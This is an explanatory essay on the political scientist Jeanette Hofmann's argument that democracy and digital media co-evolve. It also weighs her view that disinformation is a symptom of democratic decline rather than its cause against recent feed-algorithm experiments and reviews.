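# Jeanette Hofmann on digitalization, mediated democracy and the public sphere

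## Who is Jeanette Hofmann, and what view of technology and democracy do these writings dispute?

Jeanette Hofmann is a German political scientist who studies the internet, the rules that govern it and its relation to democracy. She argues that democracy and communication media develop together and shape each other. She therefore disputes a common explanation of recent political change, in which digital media cause the change and democracies only undergo it. *Mediated democracy* (Hofmann, 2019) sets out her position at length, and later essays, lectures and interviews apply it to disinformation, platforms and artificial intelligence.

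### Posts and earlier research

Hofmann holds posts at four Berlin institutions. At the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, a publicly funded institute for social research, she heads the group "Politics of Digitalization". Julia Pohle apparently co-heads it, according to bidt's *Dr. Julia Pohle*. Hofmann is also a founding director of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), which still listed her as a research director in September 2026. She is professor of internet policy at the Free University of Berlin. At the Weizenbaum Institute, which studies the networked society, she has led the group "Technology, Power and Domination" since September 2022, according to the institute's *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*. That profile also lists her as a member of acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences, since October 2025, and of the media council of Deutschlandfunk,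 the national public radio broadcaster, from January 2026 to the end of 2031.

Democracy became a subject of Hofmann's work rather late. The CV in Freie Universität Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann* begins with a 1992 doctorate on "implicit theories" in German technology policy, the unspoken assumptions with which policymakers interpreted the world. From 1995 she belonged to a WZB project on the internet as a cultural space, and from 2000 to 2007 she worked there on internet governance, or how governments, companies, engineers and civic groups make rules and technical arrangements for the internet. She also took part in that rule-making at the UN World Summit on the Information Society and the Internet Governance Forum, and from 2010 to 2013 she served as an expert on the German parliament's commission on the internet and digital society. The first seminar on democracy in the CV's teaching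 list dates from the winter of 2016/17. By 2019, when she spoke at a Berlin conference on digital society, one of her research groups was on "digitalisation and democracy", according to re:publica's *Jeanette Hofmann*.

Hofmann's earlier research influenced her later question. A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets machines from different makers exchange data, and many networks have lost out in the history of such standards. Hofmann recounts that in the 1990s the likely winner seemed to be a set of public data networks centrally controlled by the postal and telephone administrations, and that even in the United States many saw the internet as a stopgap. Someone who has followed a contest like that is unlikely to treat the winning technology as a force that sets its own direction.

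### The basic terms

The public sphere is the set of spaces and media in which people learn about, discuss and judge matters of common concern. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas made it a central idea of democratic theory with his 1962 book on its rise and transformation. *Demokratiegefährdung Online. Ein Aufriss* summarises his account, in which the public sphere lets citizens form political opinions, brings public opinion before politicians, and lets citizens critically examine what politicians do in response.

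Representative democracy is government by elected representatives, with parties and parliaments as its main institutions. It depends on a public sphere because voters can hardly judge representatives they hear nothing about. Political agency is people's capacity to act politically, alone or together, by voting, organising, protesting or speaking in public. Hofmann needs this wider notion because party membership can fall while other kinds of political action grow, and counting only members and votes would miss that growth.

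Mediatisation means both a process and the research field that studies it. In this process, communication media become part of more and more areas of social life. A political party, for instance, first times its announcements for the evening news and later cuts them into short videos. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and causes social change. Hardly anyone accepts the label today, and Hofmann more often speaks of digital media as a supposed "driver".

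### The "driver" account and its defenders

In rough outline, the driver account begins in the decades after the Second World War, when newspapers and broadcasters chose the news and most people in a country followed more or less the same events. Platforms such as Facebook and Twitter then let users publish to one another, while algorithms selected what each of them saw. Politicians and agitators could now reach the public without going through editors. Advertising money left the newspapers, angry posts spread further than sober ones, and citizens drifted into hostile camps. Populist parties, which claim to speak for the people against a corrupt elite, gained most from these changes. If the account is right, different platforms or algorithms should solve much of the problem.

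Public debate comes closest to this bare version. Martini and Brodersen (2025), who reviewed ten years of research on disinformation, observe that the debate can easily give the impression that online falsehoods explain why society is drifting apart, right-wing populists win and young people are radicalising. People can assume the same order of cause and effect when they pose a question. A European plenary in May 2026, which Digital Watch's *Opening Plenary 2026* (2026) summarises, asked whether "digital disruption of the public sphere" was stifling democracy or reviving it. One speaker, Claudia Luciani, nonetheless pointed to governments that restrict civil society and press freedom and use emergency powers, and added AI and disinformation as further threats.

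Academic versions are more careful, and they differ on the main cause. *Digitale Gewalt* (2026), a German book on digital violence, takes from Fielitz and Marcks (2019) the idea that social media are a "motor" of society's turn towards fascism. In the same sentence, it also describes social media as a constellation of conditions, which is close to Hofmann's vocabulary, so the two camps are less sharply divided than one would think from the slogans. Navarro, Bouza García and Oleart (2025) argue that social media companies have gained power, disrupted public spheres, strengthened anti-democratic actors and undermined the business model of traditional media. This is a strong causal claim, but it is about corporate power and could hold even if the technology itself had no fixed tendency.

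The scholars whom Hofmann names in 2019 are subtler still. John Keane's *Democracy and Media Decadence* (2013) describes a shift to "monitory democracy", in which many watchdogs keep questioning those in power. Hofmann reads Keane as saying that an abundance of communication structures this shift. Nick Couldry and Andreas Hepp (2017), leading authors on mediatisation, divide the history of society into successive "waves" of media. Hofmann grants that mediatisation researchers always stress that things could have gone differently, but objects that the paths not taken drop out of the story when history is organised around media revolutions. This is a criticism of emphasis, and Hofmann borrows heavily from the same authors.

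In a moderate version of this view, platforms magnify what is already there. Ralph Hertwig and Lisa Oswald argue in APuZ's *Propaganda und Desinformation* (2025) that emotions and political convictions influence how people perceive disinformation, that platforms strengthen these dynamics, and that the extent of the damage remains disputed. Hofmann would probably not need to reject any of this, except for any suggestion that platforms explain the dynamics they strengthen.

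The driver account is plausible partly because the timing fits, at least at first sight, since platforms and populist parties grew large in the same years. There is also a plausible mechanism, because journalists no longer control access to the public, and much public discussion now takes place on privately owned platforms whose aim, as *Demokratiegefährdung Online. Ein Aufriss* puts it, is not necessarily to provide the best conditions for it. Hofmann concedes a good deal about the decline of the press. In *Populism, platforms, and the challenges of science communication*, an interview with the researcher Teresa Völker, Hofmann (2025) says that platforms dominate the advertising market, younger people no longer subscribe to newspapers, and the present generation of subscribers is probably the last to pay for journalism in this way.

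Defenders of the account also answer the complaint that researchers have found little proof of large effects. Ecker and colleagues (2024), as reported by Martini and Brodersen, argue that anyone who reads the evidence that strictly must also believe that a world without digital disinformation would look just like this one. They compare disinformation to decades of tobacco marketing, which influenced people without their noticing. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats a missing measurement as proof of no effect. But it includes no estimate of the effect's size, and the same argument could be made for other slow influences, such as the weakening of parties.

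Hofmann suggests why the driver account spread so widely. In the 2025 interview she dates the surge of interest to 2016, when the Brexit referendum and the American presidential election surprised many observers, who then blamed platforms for misleading voters. The research that followed concentrated on platforms, partly because false stories are easier to trace there than across newspapers and television. Her explanation is plausible, and the point about method is a reason to treat the findings with caution. But the driver account could still be right, even if people came to believe it for poor reasons.

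Hofmann also says in the interview that the unified public sphere, whose loss proponents of the driver account lament, existed only from the postwar years to the late 1990s and owed much of its unity to editors' choices about what to cover. German media might barely mention Africa, for example, while British or French media covered it far more. If she is right, those decades are a poor standard for what is normal in a democracy. Their end still needs explaining, and platforms may be part of the explanation.

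### The objection in its plainest form

Hofmann put the objection most simply in a short speech to the thirtieth Baltic Sea Parliamentary Conference. BSPC's *Democracy in a changing media landscape* paraphrases the speech, so the wording is partly the note-taker's. Hofmann told the delegates that people usually regard digitalisation as the driver of democratic change and hold it responsible for the decline of mass media, disinformation campaigns, hate speech and populism. She thought this focus was misplaced, because technology does not act on its own. People invent it, and how they use it influences what engineers build next and gives rise to new institutions, which in turn affect who people are and how they see the world.

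Most of the evidence in the speech concerned democracy. Hofmann said that constitutions had stayed fairly stable while democratic practice had changed a great deal. Young people were no longer joining parties and did not see voting as the most important part of democracy. Parties' core electorates were shrinking, and trust in parliaments was falling in many countries. People were turning to single-issue movements, such as the climate protests of Fridays for Future. Even before Facebook and Twitter existed, people who had once mainly read newspapers had begun to voice opinions in public. Hofmann estimated that about ten per cent of the population were very active politically, and held that this minority was driving the development of digital networks by using them for new forms of engagement. One example was the "platform party", which founders set up quickly on ready-made software, often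 without formal membership. Hofmann was a bit sceptical that such parties would last.

Human beings do make technology, but a defender of the driver account can accept this. Human beings also make motorways, and a motorway can empty a village centre without anyone having wanted it to. The argument about demand is stronger. If people were leaving parties and looking for quicker, less hierarchical ways to take part before the platforms arrived, then platforms cannot have started the change, though they may have sped it up or steered it. The speech lasts only a few minutes and includes no data to support its claim that the change in demand came first.

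Hofmann rejects the idea that technology is the prime mover, but still considers its effects serious enough to legislate about. According to BSPC's record, the rest of the speech to the parliamentarians dealt with regulating platforms through Germany's Network Enforcement Law and the European Union's Digital Services Act. Both laws deal with the removal of illegal content, threaten heavy fines and require platforms to report on what they do. Beyond these measures, Hofmann wanted a strong right of appeal for users whose posts a platform takes down, since algorithms do not recognize irony or quotation, and institutional support for victims of hate speech and disinformation. In the long run, Hofmann argued, platforms should have to help people exercise their human rights as well as respect them, because platforms had become powerful enough to greatly affect those rights.

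An example shows how three claims about technology and society differ. Suppose fewer and fewer parents come to a school's evening meeting, and most parents now talk in a group chat.

In this example, "technology causes X" means that parents stopped coming to the meeting because of the chat. If so, attendance should have held up until the chat appeared, and banning the chat should bring parents back.

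The view that society shapes technology starts with the parents. Those who worked late shifts had stopped coming years before and wanted something quicker, and the app's makers noticed such groups and added polls for them. In this view, the app meets a need and has little influence of its own.

"The two co-evolve" means that each keeps changing the other. Attendance at meetings was already falling, so parents started using the chat. Once they had settled the school trip and the summer fair there, less was left to decide at the meeting, and more parents stayed away. The app's makers saw the groups grow and added tools for running them, and parents came to expect a say within the hour. Banning the chat would not restore the old meeting, because parents now expect something else.

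Hofmann defends co-evolution, although much of the Baltic speech argues that society influences technology, presumably because the audience had heard plenty about the reverse. Co-evolution is also the hardest of the three claims to test, because almost any history contains some influence in both directions. The claim is informative only when it specifies which change came first and how much each side contributed.

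### The main texts by date

- **2019:** *Mediated democracy – Linking digital technology to political agency*, an essay in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, on whose managing board Hofmann sits.
- **2020:** *Towards platform observability*, an article with the media scholar Bernhard Rieder on the public study of platforms.
- **2021:** *Digital Democracy*, a survey of the concept by Berg and Hofmann (2021).
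- **2022:** *Demokratie und Künstliche Intelligenz*, a short German text on democracy and artificial intelligence.
- **2023:** *Desinformation als Symptom: ein Überblick*, an overview for a conference volume of Germany's domestic intelligence service.
- **2025:** the interview with Völker; a Frankfurt lecture on disinformation and populism, which the news agency report epd's *Internetexpertin* (2025) covers; and a panel discussion on disinformation, with excerpts in Publix's *There's a very real danger*.

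## What does "mediated democracy" mean, and does the argument hold?

"Mediated democracy" is a way of studying democracy rather than a type of democracy. Its premise is that every representative democracy needs communication media, because voters spread over a large territory can learn about and debate common affairs only through writing, print, broadcasting or something newer. Hofmann therefore treats democracy and its media as a constellation, a set of conditions that together make certain actions possible without determining them, and asks how both took their present form.

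Hofmann (2019) sets out what she is arguing against most clearly in a shorter German version of the essay, *Mediatisierte Demokratie in Zeiten der Digitalisierung*. She makes three objections to describing digitalisation as a cause and democracy as the thing affected. People who describe it this way treat digitalisation as an actor without making clear who or what is acting. They take the technology as given, so they never ask why it developed as it did. They also assume that media and democracy exist independently of each other. The last objection needs the most support, and she looks for it in history.

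### Anderson and the newspaper

In *Imagined Communities* (1983), the political scientist Benedict Anderson asked how people came to feel they belonged to a nation when they would never meet most of its members. Much of his answer was what he called "print capitalism". The printing press was necessary, but as Hofmann remarks, printers could have gone on producing religious texts. Secularisation created readers who wanted other kinds of texts. Publishers had capital to invest, and they could find enough buyers only where many people read the same language. Print also made local languages more uniform, which enlarged the market.

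The daily newspaper came out of this combination. A paper is out of date the next day, so people read it at about the same time, and each reader knows that thousands of others are doing so too. Anderson called this a mass ceremony and thought that it gave strangers a sense of community. The press would not have produced it without secular readers, investors and a common language. Hofmann stresses that this development had no single cause. She adds that national politics in turn helped to shape the newspaper and later mass media.

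Anderson was explaining nationalism, however, and many nations with active newspapers have been ruled by emperors or dictators. His history supports the claim that a national public needs media, and therefore that representative democracy, which needs such a public, needs media too. It gives weaker support to the claim that democracy shaped the media. In *Digitalisierung, Öffentlichkeit, Demokratie*, a set of three theses from 2020, Hofmann argues that modern demands for inclusive and transparent politics influenced the formats and publishing rhythms of the press. This is plausible, but she gives no example.

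### Medium and form

Anderson was studying a change that had already happened, whereas people are still changing digital technology. To account for this, Hofmann borrows a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In Luhmann's sense, a medium is a set of possibilities, and a form is a particular way people have realised them, which can change. For example, language is a medium and a sentence is a form. We hear only sentences, never the whole language, and we discover what a language allows only by encountering new sentences.

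Radio shows why the distinction is useful. In 1932, the playwright Bertolt Brecht proposed that listeners should be able to speak as well as hear, so that radio would connect people with one another. Broadcasting from one station to many silent listeners was therefore only one form of radio, and someone who complains that "radio" makes citizens passive is complaining about that form. Forms also exclude possibilities, and Hofmann points out in the theses that societies made other kinds of participation unlikely when they settled on one-way broadcasting.

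Hofmann takes the idea of technology as a structured "space of possibilities" from the philosopher Christoph Hubig. This structure makes some actions easy and others very difficult. People try things out, succeed or fail, and gradually form general expectations about what they can achieve in the world. So in this theory, media influence people through the experience of using them.

Distinguishing a medium from its forms helps researchers avoid mistaking one form for the whole medium. Many claims about what social media do to democracy describe a single form, such as an advertising-funded feed on a privately owned site that sorts posts by predicted clicks. But the distinction explains nothing by itself. If nobody can see the limits of a medium, no observation could show that digital media as such help or harm democracy, and Hofmann grants that attempts to define their essential properties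 have been somewhat unsatisfying. Researchers can use the distinction to decide where to look, and its value depends on the histories they write with it.

### The network that most people expected to win

Her own history of this kind covers the contest between the internet and the postal administrations' data networks, which seemed likely to win in the 1990s. Engineers had built many incompatible networks since the 1970s, and two main designs remained. The postal and telephone administrations wanted each country to have a centrally run public network, linked to those of its neighbours. They optimised their common architecture, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), for services they had planned and could charge for, such as email.

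France's Minitel and Germany's Bildschirmtext (BTX) illustrate the imagined user Hofmann calls a "tele reader", a subscriber who sat at a terminal little more capable than a telephone to look up official information or order goods. In the German chapter, Hofmann mentions an attractive side of this model, which promised every citizen a connection on the same terms. But the operator controlled who could use the network and for what.

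The computer industry modelled its network on the general-purpose computer. The network would carry packets of data between machines, whatever the packets contained, without favouring any application. The design was meant for users with programmable computers, who may invent services that nobody at the centre has planned.

Hofmann connects each design with a period. The public networks belonged to the decades after the Second World War, when strong welfare states ran the infrastructure and large parties and trade unions organised society. That order was already weakening as class loyalties faded, markets outgrew the nation state, and people came to value individual freedom and cultural variety for their own sake. When governments ended the telephone monopolies in the 1980s and 1990s, the administrations could no longer impose a network by decree. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which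 sets technical standards for the internet, had a motto that began "We reject kings, presidents, and voting". Entrepreneurs saw the internet as a model for firms without hierarchies. Many Americans, who in the 1960s had associated computers with bureaucracy and the Vietnam War, now associated them with personal liberation.

This works well as an argument against technological determinism, because informed people expected a different network and a different network was possible. The positive claim, that the internet won because it suited its time, is harder to establish, because in hindsight one can find a match between almost any winner and its time. If the administrations had won, a historian could have pointed to the lasting strength of the European state. The 2020 theses also contain a tension. Hofmann writes that the internet did not owe its success to technical superiority, but also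 that the World Wide Web, which brought its international breakthrough, would have been technically impossible on the state-planned network. Openness to inventions like the Web looks very much like a technical advantage, even if people needed a liberal political climate to make use of it.

### Why social networks are a "training ground"

The essay then turns to present-day democracy, where its argument depends largely on the order of events. Long before social media, the conflict between capital and labour had weakened somewhat. Voters switched parties more often, parties moved to the centre and became harder to tell apart, and campaigns focused more on leaders than programmes. Turnout began to fall across Europe, and power shifted from parliaments to governments, companies and international organisations.

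The French historian Pierre Rosanvallon, in *Counter-Democracy* (2008), describes the "vigilant citizen" who emerged from this. Unlike the earlier "voter citizen", who trusted institutions between elections, the vigilant citizen distrusts them, watches politicians, demands transparency and uses the power to say no. Keane's "monitory democracy", with its many watchdogs, is a related idea. Hofmann uses both ideas to reverse the usual explanation, arguing that citizens who wanted to watch, object and speak up were one driver of the development of social networks. She uses the word "driver" herself, so she does not object to it when the influence runs from politics to technology.

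Social networks then made it easier for such citizens to act together, so a campaign no longer needed an office and a membership list. The political scientist Helen Margetts speaks of "tiny acts of participation", such as liking a post, sharing a picture or signing an online petition. Each act requires almost no effort, but other people can see it and take it as a sign that a cause has support. Most such causes fail, but a few grow very fast. Extinction Rebellion and Fridays for Future spread across borders in this way with little formal organisation. Established parties have begun to imitate movements, for instance by letting non-member supporters vote in leadership elections or help write the manifesto. Platform parties go further and replace the party bureaucracy with software.

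The phrase "training ground" comes from the sociologist Andreas Reckwitz, who thinks people practise being a certain kind of person through the media they use. Computer users, for example, get used to seeing options everywhere and choosing among them. Hofmann applies this to politics. On social networks, people try out ways of acting politically and learn which ones work. They come to expect quick, visible results and a direct say, and they bring these expectations into parties and movements. The metaphor suits her position because a training ground changes how people play without making them want to play.

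Users also help to produce what they see. Their clicks, links and comments supply material that algorithms use to assemble everyone's feed, though mostly without users intending it. Petrova's *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (2026) reports that X's feed favours posts that clash with users' own values, possibly because users reply to posts they dislike. The study covered 715 American users, according to 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026). If this explanation is right, users who argue with such posts cause more of them to appear. This is a very unequal kind of co-production, because the company decided that an angry reply should count as interest.

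Hofmann acknowledges this inequality. Print capitalism turned political news into a commodity that newspapers selected and sold, and "platform capitalism" does something similar with conversation. Platforms organise and standardise exchanges among users and collect the data, so citizens who discuss politics also create economic value. She concludes that political engagement now depends on infrastructure controlled by global corporations, which fits poorly with the freedom suggested by "experiment" and "training ground".

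The later texts are somewhat more balanced. In the 2020 theses Hofmann observes that the new right, which the mass media had largely kept out, was among the first political forces to use platforms effectively. People can therefore use the training ground to practise anti-democratic politics too. Berg and Hofmann describe earlier hopes that technology would make politics more direct. In the 1980s reformers hoped two-way cable television would make electronic town meetings possible, in the 1990s internet pioneers imagined a democracy beyond the reach of governments, and in the 2000s people hoped for mass participation through blogs and wikis. Berg and Hofmann think "re-intermediation" is a better description, since platforms and new organisations take over from editors and party officials as go-betweens. They also warn that movements which rely on public debate may neglect their ties to parliaments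 and parties, where binding decisions are made.

### Testing the argument

As in the Baltic speech, the order of events shows only that social media did not start the decline. They may still have sped it up, and other media may have helped cause it. Hofmann reports Keane's view that representative democracy fell into crisis while broadcasting was rising, so a defender of the driver account could reply that television started the decline and platforms continued it.

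Her rejection of causal language is also less complete than it looks. She writes that public spheres would have developed rather differently on centrally managed networks, and in the same sentence advises against thinking about this in causal terms. But when most people say that a technology had an effect, they mean roughly that things would have turned out differently without it. The third of the 2020 theses even states that digitalisation brings about an increase in contingency, the sense that institutions could be otherwise, and so exposes how fragile democratic institutions are. In a footnote to the essay, Hofmann allows that constellations may involve causal mechanisms and explains that her interest lies elsewhere. She also describes the essay as offering building blocks, not a finished model. These are fair qualifications, and they make "a constellation rather than a causal relationship"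 sound more like a choice of research interest than a finding.

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (2023), by Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, looked for evidence of these effects in 496 articles. The articles date from 2001 to 2021 and cover ten political variables, according to Hertie School's *Are digital media bad for democracy*. Digital media use was associated with more participation and better-informed citizens, often in autocracies and emerging democracies, and with lower trust, more populism and more polarisation, especially in established democracies. One co-author, Stephan Lewandowsky, concluded in University of Bristol's *New international study concludes digital media can fuel polarisation and populism* that social media use increases polarisation and reduces trust in mature democracies. But much of the evidence was correlational,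 and distrustful people may spend more time online. The contrast between types of country fits Hofmann's argument rather well, because it suggests that the political setting matters as much as the medium.

Experiments can separate cause from correlation. The best-known early ones, on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, changed people's feeds in several ways and found no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. More recent experiments have found some effects.

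*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in November 2025, reports an experiment with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 campaign. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and a language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension moved such posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feed. A week later, people who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more of them rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate this effect with about three years of change in American attitudes. But they measured it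 one day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long it lasted.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American X users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among the roughly 1,200 who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and neither change affected party identification or hostility between parties.

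Posts from news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists appeared 27 per cent more often. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and those who left it kept following the same accounts. This may explain why one of the earlier experiments, which replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, found no political effects. However, participants had chosen their original feed themselves, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the researchers could not measure.

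The largest and longest of these experiments found the smallest effect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives favoured constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or reliable news. Together, they reduced hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. In the United States, that gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge or on support for political violence.

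Small effects on individuals do not rule out large effects on society. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people who post also learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what there is for anyone to read. An experiment that alters a few thousand feeds does not change that process, so small effects in such experiments are not enough to clear the platforms of blame. Yet the process is co-evolution on a small scale, since a company rewards certain posts, people adapt, and the company's system then learns from them.

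Hofmann wrote before these experiments, but her approach suggests a good reply to them. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the platform, the period and the preferences of the platform's owner. Democrats' views hardly moved, while Republicans and independents became more conservative, so the effect also depended on what people already thought. Stray and colleagues produced a slightly different public on the same three sites by sorting the posts differently. In Luhmann's terms, the experimenters tested several forms of one medium, and their results concern those forms, not "digital media" as a whole. All the experiments also measured opinions over days or months, whereas Hofmann wants to explain a withdrawal from parties and elections that took decades.

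Giving this reply means accepting that a ranking rule can change people's political views while everything else stays the same, which is a causal relationship inside a constellation. Hofmann would have to drop the opposition between causal relationships and constellations and defend the narrower claim that a technology's effects vary with the form companies give it and the politics around it, and that this form itself needs explaining. A careful defender of the driver account could agree with most of this but would still disagree about how much faster parties lost members and governments lost trust than they would have without platforms. Six months of altered feeds cannot settle that, but comparing regions that got fast internet access or a particular platform in different years would come closer.

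## Is disinformation a cause of democratic decline or a symptom of it?

Hofmann explains disinformation much as she explains social networks. She thinks many citizens had already lost faith in democratic institutions and express this by passing on false stories, whereas in the usual account, false stories on platforms turn citizens against these institutions. She argues this most fully in *Desinformation als Symptom*, a chapter of Zentrum für Analyse und Forschung's *Meinungsbildung 2.0*, which collects papers from a 2023 conference of Germany's domestic intelligence service. In 2025 she took the argument further in the Publix discussion, the interview with Völker and the Frankfurt lecture. Medienanstalt Hessen's *Desinformation ist im Kern politisches Handeln* (2025), which announced the lecture, quotes her as saying that the debate went wrong early on, when people held platforms and algorithms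 solely responsible.

### Politicians who lie openly

The intelligence service defines disinformation as the deliberate spreading of false or misleading information by someone who knows that it is untrue and wants to influence public opinion. Many researchers add that the source hides its intention. Bodo Becker, who spoke for the service at the conference, described a clear example. In August 2022 the broadcaster ZDF and the news site t-online exposed a pro-Russian network of thousands of Facebook accounts. The accounts linked to copies of well-known news sites, including those of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *The Guardian*, that contained pro-Russian articles. The following spring, new accounts linked to a copy of the German interior ministry's site, which contained a forged bill asking people to report that they had rented a home to Ukrainians. The campaign, known as Doppelgänger, depended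 on readers mistaking the copies for the originals.

Hofmann does not deny that such campaigns exist, but thinks the definition misses a more important kind of falsehood. When Donald Trump claimed that migrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating cats and dogs, he spoke openly and under his own name. In the interview, Hofmann says that populist politicians seem not to care whether such claims are true. They expect people to support the claims whether or not they believe them, and they act as though they had the authority to define reality. She limits this to politics, since the same people still want to know whether it will rain tomorrow or their flight is on time.

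In the essay, she cites research that identifies the political elite as a central source of disinformation in Britain, Austria, Hungary, Italy, Turkey, Slovenia, Brazil, Russia and the United States, among others. Her German example, in the Publix discussion, is a claim by Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrat who later became chancellor, that people could not get a dentist's appointment because of refugees. Many newspapers and broadcasters refuted it at once. Curd Knüpfer, who researches right-wing media, replied that such scrutiny still works with a politician like Merz, but that established media will not be able to keep it up.

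### How false claims spread, and why people repeat them

During the 2016 American campaign, a story spread online that leading Democrats were running a child-abuse ring from a pizzeria in Washington. "Pizzagate" became famous around the world, although few people saw the posts that started it. According to Hofmann, most people heard about it from newspapers and television. Partisan outlets spread such stories because they serve a shared political agenda, and independent outlets because the stories seem newsworthy or because journalists think neutrality requires letting every side speak. In Frankfurt she named Nius, Bild and Welt as German outlets that pass on politicians' disinformation, according to Medienanstalt Hessen's *Ver-rückte Wahrnehmungen, ver-rückte Wahrheiten* (2025).

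She does give platforms a part in this, as a "prelude" in which rumours and bizarre stories circulate before fringe media and then the mass media take them up. Without platforms, she says, disinformation would still exist and would "just spread differently". She may be conceding more than she intends. If editors cover a story because it is already popular online, the platform is one cause of the coverage, and a story that spreads differently may also spread much less.

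Hofmann argues that many people share claims to show which side they are on, and that researchers too often attribute the spread of falsehoods to a gullible public. Someone who insists that the 2020 American election was stolen is declaring loyalty to Trump, whether or not they believe it. A false story works as well as a true one for this purpose, and may work better, because repeating something that journalists and experts have rejected is also a way of rejecting them.

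Hofmann's colleague Wolfgang Schulz, a legal scholar, reasons similarly. In *Epistemische Grundlagen der Demokratie*, Schulz (2026) discusses the claim that Trump's 2017 inauguration drew the largest crowd in American history. In his view, people who stick to it after seeing the aerial photographs are professing their political faith. He considers an invented claim of election fraud worse, because those who make it demand that everyone accept it as fact while dismissing as partisan the courts and election officials who could check it. They thereby attack the means by which anyone could tell true from false.

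This is close to what Hofmann means by a struggle over "epistemic authority", the standing to say what counts as knowledge. People can check only a fraction of what they know, so they have to trust scientists, journalists and courts. Populists attack that trust and ask people to trust an individual instead. According to epd's report of the lecture, Hofmann's example is Trump's campaign against American universities. When the ZDF journalist Nicole Diekmann asked why so many users do not question false stories, Hofmann suggested that many people want to be disinformed, because they no longer believe in shaping society together and want a weapon against democracy.

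That was a guess, and it is hard to test, because a repost looks the same whether or not the person believes it. However, the symptom thesis could still hold even if most people believe what they repost. Martini and Brodersen (2025), in *Demokratiegefährdung durch Desinformation*, cite work by Libby Jenke (2024) showing that hostility towards the other political camp can lead people to believe false claims. Their belief would then be sincere but still a symptom of political division.

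### How many people see disinformation

At Publix, the interviewer asked Hofmann about a survey in which 81 per cent of Germans considered disinformation a significant threat to democracy. The figure comes from *Disconcerted Public* (Bernhard, Schulz et al., 2024), a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung. These respondents agreed that disinformation endangers social cohesion as well as democracy. Hofmann replied that few people encounter disinformation directly on social media. She said the few reports on Germany put the share at between two and seven per cent of the population.

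She did not say which reports she meant. In the essay she writes that disinformation makes up from less than one to six per cent of people's online news consumption, and about one per cent in Germany. This is a share of news, whereas the other figure counts people. If one item in a hundred were false and the false items were spread evenly, someone who read ten items a day would see about three false ones a month, so a tiny share of the news could reach nearly everyone.

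Disinformation spreads very unevenly. Grinberg and colleagues (2019), whom Hofmann cites, studied Twitter during the 2016 campaign and found that 0.1 per cent of users posted about 80 per cent of the false news, while one per cent of users accounted for about 80 per cent of exposure to it. Heavy consumers tend to be very interested in politics and deeply distrustful of the established parties. This supports Hofmann's objection to comparing disinformation with an epidemic, since people do not have to seek out a disease to catch it.

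Surveys give a quite different impression. Becker reported at the conference that in the summer of 2023, 54 per cent of respondents told the polling firm forsa they had at least occasionally met politically motivated disinformation online. Some may have been thinking of a single case, and others may call any report they dislike disinformation. Bernhard and colleagues found that 70 per cent of their respondents thought other people ran a high risk of being influenced, but only 16 per cent thought they themselves did. They cannot all be right, and the result suggests that part of the alarm rests on a low opinion of one's fellow citizens.

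A bigger problem with the low figures is that studies of this kind usually count visits and links to websites that researchers have classified as untrustworthy, so they would miss a respectable newspaper's report of what Trump said about Springfield. The figures are therefore good evidence that made-up stories from dubious sites are rare, but they are almost no help in estimating how often people hear falsehoods from politicians. Hofmann uses the narrow meaning of disinformation when she gives numbers but switches to the broad one in her explanation. If she is right that established media carry the claims of political elites to a mass audience, the share of Germans who encounter disinformation must be far higher than seven per cent.

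### Does it change what people do?

In Frankfurt, Hofmann said that there was no robust scientific evidence that disinformation changes people's behaviour. The reviews that Martini and Brodersen summarise are consistent with this. Robin Mansell and colleagues drew on more than 1,500 publications and found no robust proof of the damage to democracy that people often assume, particularly in the global North. Gillian Murphy and colleagues (2023) examined 555 publications on experiments with misinformation. Researchers measured whether participants believed the misinformation in 78 per cent of the studies, and demonstrated an effect on behaviour outside the digital world in only one. In that experiment, Zach Bastick (2021) tested whether a video unconsciously changed people's finger-tapping, and he deliberately left politics out.

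These reviews show that effects are small, but also that researchers have tested very little. *Auswirkungen Systemischer Risiken* (2025), a study from Hofmann's own institute, HIIG, reports that the Doppelgänger campaign undoubtedly existed, but that hardly any researchers have measured how many people see disinformation or how it affects their votes. In the essay, Hofmann writes more cautiously than she spoke in Frankfurt. She calls it almost impossible to establish reliable causal links between disinformation and people's votes or worldviews, and she cites a 2023 survey in which experts disagreed about whether disinformation had substantially influenced the 2016 American election. Psychologists and data analysts were more inclined than political scientists to think it effective.

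Hofmann leans towards a finding from election research of the 1940s and 1950s that campaigns mostly strengthen opinions people already hold. At Publix, the legal scholar Clara Iglesias-Keller said that disinformation rarely changes how people vote but is very effective with particular political groups. If a small group becomes more radical, the consequences may be grave even though the average barely moves. Martini and Brodersen mention Myanmar, where researchers suspect that social media campaigns intensified the violence against the Rohingya.

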